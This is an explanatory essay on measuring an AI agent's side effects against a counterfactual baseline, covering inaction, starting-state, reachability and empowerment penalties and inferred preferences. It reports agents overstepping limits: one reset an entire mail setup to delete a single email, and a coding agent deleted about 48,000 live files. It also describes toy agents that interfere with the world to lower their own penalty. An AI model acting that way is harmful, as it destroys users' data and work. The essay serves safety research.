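# Measuring an agent's effects against the future that would have happened without it

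## Which changes did the agent cause?

An artificial agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task. Its designers usually specify the result they want and leave the method to the agent, which can reach that result while damaging things nobody thought to mention. Researchers use the term "side effect" for any change that the agent causes but its task does not require. One family of methods subtracts points from the agent's score when it changes its surroundings. But surroundings also change for other reasons, and an agent penalized for those changes too has a reason to prevent them. The designer therefore compares the future the agent brings about with a hypothetical one in which it did nothing or followed some harmless default course, and penalizes the agent only for the difference.

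### Why a list of forbidden effects runs out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water standing on the shortest path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, even without a malfunction. The reward contains no term for the vase, so saving even a second is worth breaking it.

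The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and each of these needs its own penalty. A more powerful machine needs a longer list of penalties. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of a designer who forbids a system to kill anyone, then finds that a more capable system must also be forbidden to imprison people or take away their sense of liberty, with no obvious end to the list.

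Software agents run into the same problem on ordinary computers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on language models their own email accounts and broad control of a machine. One agent was pressed to delete a single email but had no tool for it, so it proposed resetting its whole local mail setup. The person asking, who was not the agent's owner, approved, and the agent went ahead. The owner had to reinstall everything, and the email was still on the provider's server. A list of bans written beforehand would probably not have included resetting the mail setup.

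Broad bans are shorter, but they prohibit too much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, and finds harm outside the project folder in 42% of them. A rule against touching anything outside the folder would have stopped that harm, but also a lot of normal work, since programs read the user's configuration files and installers write to shared directories.

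OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, handles this with a general aim that the assistant should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. The list that follows includes sent emails, deleted files and money spent, but only as examples. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is that a description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.

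A general penalty for change could replace the list. The argument for it is that people have already arranged their rooms, offices and file systems more or less as they like, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to make things worse than better. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task. Designers can usually write the first part. A penalty on large changes stands in for the second, but only roughly, because some unrequested changes are neutral or welcome.

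### A reward with a penalty in it

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which describes it at that moment, including where the box is and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action $a_t$. A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, possibly with some randomness. The agent then receives a reward, $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state, $s_{t+1}$, which depends on the old state, the action and perhaps chance. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less.

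The no-op action has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. For a robot on wheels, this might mean standing still.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward with its penalty as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the ordinary task reward. In the second, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. Both have the index $t+1$ because an action taken at step $t$ first has effects one step later. The deviation measure, $d$, expresses the difference between the two states as a single number, which is zero when they don't differ in any way that $d$ measures. The penalty weight, $\beta$, sets how much is subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation. If $\beta$ is zero, the agent again has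 no penalty for breaking vases.

The notation doesn't specify the baseline. The designer could use the room as the robot found it, or the room as it would be now if the robot had stood still throughout, and this choice affects how the agent behaves. The baseline doesn't have to be a good state of affairs. A robot that never moves matches a do-nothing baseline perfectly, even though it delivers no boxes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, which is separate from how well the agent performs its task.

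### Comparing two futures

The most direct baseline is the agent's starting state. Amodei and colleagues call this a very naive approach, because an agent using it would resist every source of change, including other people's actions. They next suggested comparing the future state under the agent's current policy with the future state under a hypothetical policy, $\pi_{null}$, in which the agent acts very passively. For example, a robot might stand in place and move none of its motors. Changes that would happen anyway appear in both futures, so they cancel, leaving only the changes the agent caused.

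This is an ordinary way of thinking about causes, in which the robot caused the vase to break if the vase would otherwise have stayed whole. It also doesn't require a list of vases and sockets. Armstrong and Levinstein had worked out a similar idea in a manuscript dated 2015, which compares worlds in which someone successfully turns the AI on with worlds in which the AI stays off.

During ten minutes in the room with the box, the wall clock advances and a person drinks a cup of tea. The robot moves the box and breaks the vase on the way.

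| Feature of the room | At the start | Ten minutes later, with the robot | Ten minutes later, without the robot | Differs from the start? | Differs from the robot-free future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 10:00 | 10:10 | 10:10 | yes | no |
| Cup | full | empty | empty | yes | no |
| Box | left side | right side | left side | yes | yes |
| Vase | whole | broken | whole | yes | yes |
| **Changes counted** | | | | **4** | **2** |

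If we compare the outcome with the starting state, we find four changes, and a robot penalized for all four could lower its penalty by taking the tea away. Comparing the outcome with the future that would have happened without the robot leaves the two changes the robot caused, the box and the vase.

The robot-free future is a better baseline than the starting state of the room, but it is harder to obtain. The starting state is known, while the designer (or the agent) has to predict the robot-free future because nobody ever observes it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a simulated world for studying side effects, describes the same trade-off. Using the starting state requires no computation but makes every natural process count as a side effect, while using the do-nothing future requires a full simulation.

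The table is also simpler than any real room, since it covers only four features that someone chose. The robot has also warmed the air slightly and left marks on the carpet. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that, physically speaking, everything an AI does or fails to do has some impact on the future. A usable comparison has to leave out most of these effects.

A recent version for software agents is quite explicit about the choice of features. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the risks of their actions, roughly as an insurer would. Its definition starts from the parts of the outside world that a contract names, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. An action has side effects if, compared with a null action, it changes the probabilities for the next state of at least one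 of those parts, and if the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change by itself. Payments and sent emails qualify, but the agent's internal reasoning doesn't. This definition also needs a list, but a list of places to look is much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong in them.

### The box counts too

The comparison attributes two changes to the robot, and one of them is moving the box, which was its task. Without the robot, the box would still be on the wrong side of the room. Comparing futures identifies the changes the agent caused, but it can't tell which of them the designer wanted and which the designer would have hated. In the formula, that distinction depends on the task reward and $\beta$.

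An example with made-up numbers illustrates this. Let $d$ be the number of features that differ from the future without the robot, and let the penalty apply once, at the end. Delivering the box by the short route, through the vase, earns 10 points. Going around the vase takes longer and earns 9. Standing still earns 0.

- Short route: $10 - 2\beta$
- Way around: $9 - \beta$
- Standing still: $0$

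If $\beta$ is below 1, the robot still breaks the vase. If it is above 9, the robot leaves the box where it is. Between those values, the robot goes around the vase and delivers the box, as the designer wanted. That range is wide because the detour loses few points and the task earns many. If the detour lost 8 points instead of 1, going around would earn only 2, and no value of $\beta$ would make it the robot's best choice.

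Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an omelette. An agent has to break eggs to make one, and a broken egg is as irreversible as a broken vase. But walking into the vase only saves a little time, while breaking the eggs makes the omelette possible, so a suitable $\beta$ deters the first and permits the second. They also use this example to argue for a penalty over a strict prohibition, since a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette no matter how large the reward for it.

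If a large reward can outweigh the penalty, a large enough one will outweigh it even when the agent does real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want the task reward to have an upper limit that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, and the penalty to have no upper limit. Past a certain point, the agent then gains nothing by causing more disruption.

Even a sensible penalty tends to reduce useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested agents built on language models that could grant one another favors, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty for that harm cut its rate among the "trap" favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of all requests granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents that had asked for help fell by the same margin. The experimenters had named the harm in advance, so this is evidence about the useful work lost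 to a penalty more than about a general penalty on change, which would have to work without that knowledge.

In September 2026, a coding agent made both wanted and unwanted changes during one cleanup. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer had told the agent to rebuild a test copy of a software project and leave the live files alone. The old copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the live files, and the agent's cleanup followed them. It removed about 55,550 files. The job required removing about 7,300 of these, but 48,218 were live files. Without the agent, nearly all of the removed files would presumably still exist, so the comparison counts both the wanted and the unwanted deletions as the agent's effects.

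A penalty for deleting files probably wouldn't have saved the live files by itself. Lindner and colleagues consider only side effects that would remain even if the agent had found the best possible policy for its reward. Breaking the vase is one of these, since it earns the agent more reward. But according to TechRadar, the coding agent failed to recognize the links as links, and a penalty can only deter deletions that the agent foresees.

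Lindner and colleagues group a builder's decisions into the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight. Before choosing a baseline, the builder should check whether a simpler penalty would do. If it won't, the builder has to decide what the agent would have done instead (doing nothing is a poor default for a robot already carrying a heavy box), when the hypothetical future splits off from the real one, and how to predict that future. After choosing the measure and the weight, the builder still has to decide how to attribute changes with several causes, and then test the agent.

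## Simpler penalties and when they are enough

Several penalties measure how far things have moved from the agent's starting state, whether the agent could still get back there, or how much it could do next. They don't require predicting the future without the agent or defining what it means to do nothing. Another method infers people's preferences from how they had arranged the environment before the agent arrived. Each of these methods fails in known ways, but in some settings those failures can't happen, and comparing against a hypothetical future only adds work.

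### Distance from the starting state

The designer records the starting state, $s_0$, and uses it as the baseline at every step, so the penalty is $\beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s_0)$. The simplest $d$ counts the features that have changed. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) uses such a count for skills, which are short learned routines like picking up a tool. Each skill has target variables it is supposed to change, and its side effects are the other variables that differ between its first and last states. If the task is to move a box, the box's movement isn't counted, but only because someone has specified in advance that the box should move.

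The count correctly penalizes two broken vases twice as much as one, and the agent can cancel the penalty for a displaced chair by putting it back. But the count goes wrong when things change without the agent's help.

To show this, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world representing a restaurant with a sushi conveyor belt. After each of the agent's actions, the belt moves a dish one square toward a diner at the end, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there directly or by an equally long route that takes the dish off the belt.

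Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to touch the dish. Suppose the designer penalizes it for every step at which the dish no longer exists, since the dish existed at the start. The agent is then penalized if the diner eats the dish, but it can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which leaves the diner hungry. This is called interference, where the agent stops a change that other people or nature would have made, in order to lower its own penalty. In the experiments, the agent also interfered under starting-state penalties that measured lost options.

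*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty remains, and checks whether any policy scores better than the default policy, such as doing nothing. If one does, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere. In the restaurant, if $n$ steps remain once the dish has reached the diner, doing nothing incurs a penalty of $n\beta$ and removing the dish incurs none, so the incentive exists for every positive $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ can only make the incentive small enough for the task reward to outweigh, and here the task reward is the same either way.

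An agent can also break something to keep it from changing. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) put a toy train on a track in a room that a robot had to cross. The penalty's features included the train's location, which changed as the train ran. The agent with a starting-state penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) rejects the starting-state baseline for the same general reason, that it can penalize changes the agent's actions didn't cause.

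Software agents face a version of this problem whenever other people are working on the same files. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file after a simulated colleague had changed a different paragraph. In all four variants they tried, restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the colleague's work. In a database test, the agent created a table and a user later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. Both restorations are perfect when measured by distance from the starting state.

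A three-way merge did better in the same file test. It used the saved original to remove the agent's edit while keeping the colleague's. When the two edits fell on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The merged file is in effect what the file would now be if the agent had never touched it, so this method still uses the hypothetical future, which is easy to compute in this setting.

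### Keeping the start within reach

A more forgiving penalty lets the agent change things as long as it could change them back. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor, above 0 and at most 1, that lowers the value of a slow return. The maximum picks out the policy that gets back best. If no policy ever gets back, the number of steps is infinite and reachability is 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the speed of the return doesn't matter, and $R$ is the highest achievable probability of getting back.

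The unreachability penalty is one minus this number. With the starting state as baseline,

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s_0) = 1 - R(s_t; s_0).$$

The cases below are invented, but the arithmetic follows from the definition.

| What the agent has done | Steps needed to restore the start | Penalty, $\gamma_r = 0.99$ | Penalty, $\gamma_r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moved a chair | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
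| Rearranged the furniture | 100 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Broken one vase | no way back | 1 | 1 |
| Broken a hundred vases | no way back | 1 | 1 |

The upper rows are sensible because harm that nobody can repair usually matters more than a chair out of place, and the penalty reflects this without a list of fragile objects. Agents trained to take reversibility into account can also be much safer in practice. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two benchmark environments, but the agent there could roll back its mistakes, and the paper identifies the rollback as the critical part.

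The problem is in the bottom two rows. The penalty reaches its maximum when the first vase breaks, so breaking the other ninety-nine adds nothing to it. If the task requires an irreversible step, the agent incurs the maximum penalty just by doing its job. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) point out that once an agent making an omelette has cracked its first egg, a reversibility penalty gives it no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire.

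*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows how easily this happens. In one of its grid worlds, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. But the agent would then be standing on the other side of the box, so the exact starting state is out of reach on this route too. The penalty is 1 either way, so the agent takes the short route. Leaving the agent's own position out of the state would presumably fix this particular failure, since the box alone can return to its place, but it would not make a broken egg whole again.

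Changing the baseline doesn't help, because the fault is in the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues found the same failure in the box world with every baseline they tried. They proposed a replacement measure, relative reachability, which counts how many states have become harder to reach and so reflects the size of the damage.

The unreachability penalty doesn't cause interference in the sushi restaurant, but only because the starting state there becomes unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty is stuck at 1, so it has no influence on the agent and wouldn't protect a vase in that restaurant either. In a world where the agent could keep the starting state reachable by stopping someone else's irreversible action, the penalty would again give it a reason to do so.

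Researchers who study software agents have widely adopted reversibility, which has the same limit there. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Their draft labels put 115 of them in the irreversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. An agent that handles email will therefore routinely take irreversible steps. Waghmare and Sufi say they don't treat reversibility as a substitute for judging how severe an action is.

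Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score an agent's proposed tool calls between 0 and 1 by searching for a sequence of further calls that would undo them. The least reversible step sets the score, so one irreversible step brings it to 0. They then vetoed any call that changed data and scored below 0.80. Average task reward improved in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type, mostly for weaker models handling airline bookings. Stronger models often did worse with the veto. Some of that loss may come from refusing calls that the task required (the omelette problem), but the experiment doesn't separate this from other causes.

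### Limiting what the agent could do

A cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics hasn't damaged anything yet. Amodei and colleagues use this example to motivate a penalty on influence, which would discourage the agent from getting into positions where it could easily do harm. The best-known measure of influence is empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register. Written in terms of later states, this is

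$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

$A$ is the agent's next action or next several actions, and $S'$ is the state that follows. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits someone would learn about $S'$ from knowing $A$. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, even if it never does it.

An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but it has more if it holds a key. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, found the same pattern in agents browsing websites. They estimated a related quantity, based on the actions an agent actually tends to take, and it rose sharply when an agent entered a valid username and password for an administrator's panel. The estimate rose without anyone specifying that logging in was important, which makes the method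 attractive to designers who want to notice when an agent acquires access.

Using empowerment as a penalty is another matter, because bits measure how finely the agent can control things and not how much those things matter. Amodei and colleagues describe a button that cuts electrical power to a million homes. The agent can press it or leave it. Where outcomes follow from actions with certainty, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart and bring about, so the button gives it

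$$\log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

An agent that can set twenty desk lamps on or off independently can produce $2^{20}$ patterns, which is 20 bits. A penalty on empowerment would be twenty times larger for the lamps than for the blackout. Amodei and colleagues add the case of a bystander who writes down everything the agent does. Because the record is perfect, empowerment is at its maximum, even though the only effect on the world is the writing in a notebook.

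The penalty also gives the agent a reason to get rid of its own options. Suppose a vase is the only thing within reach, and ten steps remain. While the vase is whole, the agent can break it or not, so its empowerment is one bit, and the penalty over ten such steps is $10\beta$. Once the vase is broken, only one outcome is possible and empowerment is zero. The agent can therefore avoid nearly all of the penalty by breaking the vase immediately.

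Empowerment is also hard to measure. It depends on the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the calculation covers. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and that changing it can make empowerment jump. For example, a door eleven steps away adds nothing at a horizon of ten. Song and colleagues found that irrelevant activity inflated their estimates because it looked like influence. One model left the test site for outside websites in 40% of its runs on one set of tasks, and small models made up invalid tool calls that produced a variety of error messages.

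Rewarding empowerment instead of penalizing it would protect the vase, since breaking the vase removes an option. But it would also give the agent a reason to take the diner's sushi, to keep that option open. Krakovna and colleagues also considered penalizing only a loss of empowerment relative to some baseline. They found that this penalty can miss the loss of one option if the agent creates another, for example by replacing the sushi with a vase, because total empowerment can stay the same.

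Some recent work measures people's power instead of the agent's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that an AI with the goal of preserving people's power would have reason to avoid irreversible changes. The choice of measure still matters a great deal, because the problem with the lamps and the button can also arise when measuring the user's power. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant maximizing a person's empowerment can prefer an interface with broad control over things irrelevant to the person's goals, even when another interface would let the person reach every goal they might have.

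### Inferring preferences from the starting state

A penalty on distance from the starting state treats every feature of the room as equally worth keeping. Shah and colleagues improved on this by asking why the room looks the way it does. If people have walked around a vase for months without breaking it, they probably want it intact.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, imagines a person, Alice, who acted in the room for $T$ steps before the robot arrived. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with unknown weights $\theta$, and that she usually, though not always, chose actions that served it. For any candidate $\theta$, the probability of finding the room as it is comes from adding up all the pasts that could have led there:

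$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

The algorithm then searches for the weights that best explain the room, with a mild prior that keeps them from growing too large. It adds these weights to those of the task the designer specified, using a factor to set the balance between the two.

Suppose Alice crossed the room five times, and that if she didn't care about the vase, each crossing had an even chance of breaking it. The vase would then survive with probability $1/32$, or about 3%. If she did care, say it would survive with probability 95%. An intact vase is therefore evidence that she cared, by about 30 to 1. The carpet looks the same whether or not she minded walking on it, so the robot learns almost nothing from it about her preferences.

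This method can reward changes, which the other penalties can't. In one test world the toy train needed fresh batteries, and at the start the train was running and there was one battery fewer than before. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so the robot delivered the remaining battery, although its stated task didn't mention this. The penalties on distance and lost reachability treated using up a battery as a side effect. Shah and colleagues say it isn't clear that it is desirable for a robot to take on jobs it has inferred for itself.

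The inference only covers hazards that Alice had a chance to trigger. When the vase stood far from any path she would have taken, the robot couldn't infer her wishes from the fact that it was intact, and walked through it. When the algorithm didn't know where Alice had started, it included pasts in which she did pass the vase, and the robot went around. Shah and colleagues also give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but human action didn't put there, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it. The method also needs hand-written features and a known model of how the environment works, and it replaces simulating an unrealized future with simulating an unobserved past.

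*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later recast the idea. It treats the state of the room as a choice people made among all the states they could have left it in, which makes that state a kind of human feedback, like rewards and punishments.

Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in changing environments, because it relies on the starting state. The toy train is some evidence against this. The train's location did not help explain the starting state, so the algorithm gave it no weight and the robot left the train alone. But a train going around a track is an easy case. With a full plate on the table, the result would presumably depend on whether Alice had a chance to eat in the simulated past. If she had the chance and the plate is still full, the algorithm might infer that she likes full plates.

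### What speaks for simplicity

A designer who uses the starting state as the baseline doesn't have to predict a future or define inaction. When a prediction is wrong, the penalty includes changes the agent didn't cause or leaves out changes it did.

In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues could estimate reachability from moves the agent had already made, but for the outcomes of doing nothing they gave the agent a perfect model of the environment. A perfect model is easy to supply in a grid world and hard to get anywhere else. (Reachability and empowerment aren't free either, since both depend on what the agent could do next.)

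Sometimes the starting state is also the better baseline. Leike and colleagues observe that an inaction baseline causes problems when inaction leads to a bad outcome, and suggest a past state that people considered desirable as an alternative. For example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end unless a robot rescues it. The future without the robot contains a broken vase, so the rescue is a departure from that future. Compared with the starting state, when the vase was whole, the rescue changes at most the vase's position.

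In one kind of world the two baselines are the same, and the choice between them disappears. Let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ if the agent does nothing for one step. The inaction baseline after $t$ steps is what we get by applying $I$ to the starting state $t$ times. If the agent is the only source of change and inaction leaves the world as it is, then $I(s) = s$ for every state. Applying $I$ any number of times to $s_0$ gives $s_0$ again, so

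$$s_t^{(0)} = s_0 \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $s_t^{(0)}$ is the state that would hold at step $t$ if the agent had done nothing since the start. The box world is like this. Nothing in it moves unless the agent pushes it, and both baselines give the same penalty at every step.

The argument only used the starting state, so the weaker condition $I(s_0) = s_0$ is enough. The room has to be at rest when the agent arrives, but it may contain things that the agent could set in motion later. If the robot nudges a ball and the ball rolls into the vase, the starting state is still the right comparison, because the ball would have stayed put without the robot. Both halves of the original condition matter, though. A robot that starts out holding a tray may be alone in the room, but the tray falls if the robot switches off.

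The condition also applies only to the features that the penalty measures. If the designer drops the clock and the cup of tea from the penalty in the earlier example, the penalty counts only the box and the vase under both baselines. However, the robot can then spill the tea without being penalized.

Many software tasks come close to meeting the condition, because an agent working on a private copy of a project that no one else edits is nearly the only source of change. In the file tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring the saved copy worked every time when nobody had edited the file after the agent, but it destroyed work when somebody had.

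Agreement between the baselines doesn't rescue a poor measure. The unreachability penalty fails in the box world even though the two baselines coincide there.

### A checklist for the designer

1. If the agent did nothing from the start, would any feature in the penalty change before the task ends? If not, use the starting state. It gives the same baseline as inaction, for less work.
2. If some features would change, could the agent do any harm through them? If it couldn't, drop them from the penalty and use the starting state for the rest. If it could, the designer needs a prediction of the future without the agent.
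3. Might other people add to or edit the things the agent is changing? If so, don't reward a return to the starting state, because their work may go with it.
4. Does the task need even one irreversible step? If it does, unreachability won't limit the damage beyond that step, and the designer needs a measure that grows with the harm.
5. Is the main worry that the agent will acquire access or tools? An empowerment estimate may be useful for monitoring. As a penalty, it needs a separate check for options with large consequences and for options the agent could remove by destroying something.
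6. Have people been living or working among the things the agent might damage, and is there a usable model of how they behave? If so, the starting state may reveal which changes they would mind. It won't reveal much about hazards they never came near.

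## Defining what the agent would have done instead

Before anyone can predict the future without the agent, the designer has to decide what "without the agent" means. The default policy is the course of action that generates this baseline future. In the room with the vase, the choice of default hardly mattered, because the vase stays whole whether the robot stands still or was never delivered. The choice matters much more for a self-driving van on a motorway at 100 km/h. The designer could compare the van's trip with a future in which the van stayed in the depot, its controls went dead, or an ordinary person was driving. These futures differ so much that the same trip would receive very different penalties depending on which one the designer chose.

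### Nobody switched the agent on

In the baseline that Armstrong and Levinstein use, the AI stays off. To give that world a definite probability, they make the start depend on a physical accident. The start signal travels along a wire through some noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. They call the event that the signal gets through $X$. If the gas blocks the signal, the event is $\neg X$ ("not X") and the AI stays off. The penalty then depends on how far apart these two probabilities are, across possible worlds $w$ described in fairly coarse terms:

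$$P(w \mid X) \quad \text{and} \quad P(w \mid \neg X).$$

The designers built the AI to use it, so they want $X$ to be almost certain. The comparison still works if the gas blocks only one signal in a million, because $P(w \mid \neg X)$ covers everything that might happen when the signal is blocked. But the chance of a blocked signal can't be zero, or $P(w \mid \neg X)$ would be undefined.

Conditioning on a blocked signal also raises the probability of anything else a blocked signal is evidence for. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, while a power cut, which would also block it, happens on one day in ten thousand (both numbers are invented). Given $\neg X$, the probability of a power cut is then about 99%. The baseline is a world with a blackout, so the AI could cause a blackout with almost no penalty. To avoid this, the gas has to be by far the most likely reason for a failed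 start. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but mention that a causal version might suit better. That version would estimate what follows if the signal stops and everything before it stays the same.

People's reactions are a bigger problem for this baseline than power cuts. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that someone who presses the button to start the AI and sees nothing happen will probably press it again. The baseline is then a world in which the AI starts a minute late. If the AI does the same damage in both worlds, the two futures match and the penalty is close to zero. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI could be designed to leave later attempts out of its calculation, but they don't work out how.

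They also propose sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is running, whereas boxes in AI safety usually serve to confine a system. People then behave the same way in both worlds, so any visible difference comes from the AI's decisions and not from its mere existence.

That stops working once the AI produces something useful. A sensible answer from the box reveals that the AI is on, and people may report it, argue about it and change their plans because of it. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that there may then be no safe setting of the penalty weight, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large effect. One remedy is to put a substitute in the box, such as a chatbot or a random generator, to answer whenever the AI is off.

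In one example, an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand. If the AI is off, its box names a stock at random, so the default is a substitute that does the same job badly. Later, people announce whether the tip beat all the other stocks. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce a success, which happens one time in a thousand when the pick is random. The AI is therefore not penalized for making a winning tip far more likely, but it is penalized if the world differs in other ways from one in which a random pick happened to win.

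Later researchers mostly replaced "never switched on" with "switched on but doing nothing". Lindner and colleagues point out that these differ, since an agent can influence its surroundings just by being there. For example, a robot that stops in a doorway blocks everyone who wants to get through. It has caused no change compared with a robot that does nothing in the same doorway, but it has blocked the doorway compared with no robot at all. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* includes this distinction in its notation, with a table of transition probabilities for each of the agent's actions and a separate one, $P_\emptyset$, for how the world develops when nobody deploys the agent.

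### A no-op at every step

Doing nothing is a popular default because it is easy to specify. A simulator usually has a no-op action already, which the designer only has to repeat. Krakovna and colleagues used this default in their experiments, and it is hard to object to for a cleaning robot standing on a floor.

Amodei and colleagues pointed out early on that suddenly ceasing to act may not be passive at all if a robot is carrying a heavy box. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a self-driving car about to enter a curve, and extend the point to any task that takes a series of actions and causes harm if interrupted. Many software tasks are like this. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database to a new server may leave customers with two incomplete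 copies.

A dangerous default also distorts the penalty for small side effects. Suppose a car is entering a curve with a passenger holding a full cup of coffee. The penalty counts the features that differ from the no-op future, in which the car leaves the road.

| Feature | Default (no-op) | Careful driving | Careless driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | wrecked | intact | intact |
| Passenger | hurt | unhurt | unhurt |
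| Coffee | spilled | in the cup | spilled |
| **Differences from the default** | | **3** | **2** |

The careless driver isn't penalized for spilling the coffee, because it would have spilled in the crash anyway. With this particular count, spilling it even lowers the penalty from $3\beta$ to $2\beta$, and both drivers are penalized for avoiding the crash. A measure that counted only losses would penalize neither driver, so it would remove the reward for spilling the coffee but would still not discourage spilling.

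Starting the default earlier, before the car has gained speed, solves the problem only if the agent was in control from the start. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that takes over from a human driver mid-drive, so the car is already moving in the first state.

For some jobs, a short script is enough to fix the default. The default for the agent moving the database could be to finish or reverse the current step and then do nothing. But someone has to write a script for each kind of task, and a script isn't enough for driving a car in traffic.

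### A safe policy that does the job badly

Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing the null action with a safe policy, one that designers know has few side effects even if it performs poorly. The agent then looks for improvements to that policy. For the van, the safe policy might hold the lane, keep a long distance from the vehicle ahead and drive slowly.

Policies like this exist in some fields. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents against a default that they call a base policy. One of their simulated tasks was giving insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The base policy for this task was a network trained to imitate a conventional feedback controller that used settings from the simulator's original designers. It scored −72.6 thousand on a measure of patient health, where higher is better, while an agent trained directly on that measure scored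 −43.4 thousand. The base policy was therefore usable but left a lot of room for improvement.

Lindner and colleagues are less optimistic about finding such a policy in general. Designing one from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always feasible. They say that finding safe defaults for continuous control is an open problem that must be solved before these penalties can be used there.

Any side effects of such a policy become part of the baseline. If the slow van regularly wakes people by reversing with a loud alarm at night, the agent can make the same noise without penalty. The policy may also be safe only in the situations its designers had in mind. A lane-keeping program tuned for 80 km/h may do badly if the comparison has it take over a van that the agent has already brought to 130 km/h. Improvements count as deviations too, so the task reward has to outweigh the penalty for arriving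 earlier than the slow van, just as it had to outweigh the penalty for moving the box.

### What people expected

Another possibility is to compare what someone did with what you expected them to do. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the toy-train experiment, proposed this in an exchange with Victoria Krakovna, who led the sushi experiments, about what it means for someone else's behavior to have an impact on you. Comparing with expectations often gives the same result as comparing with inaction. For example, you don't expect a particular stranger to steal your wallet, so the theft is an impact either way.

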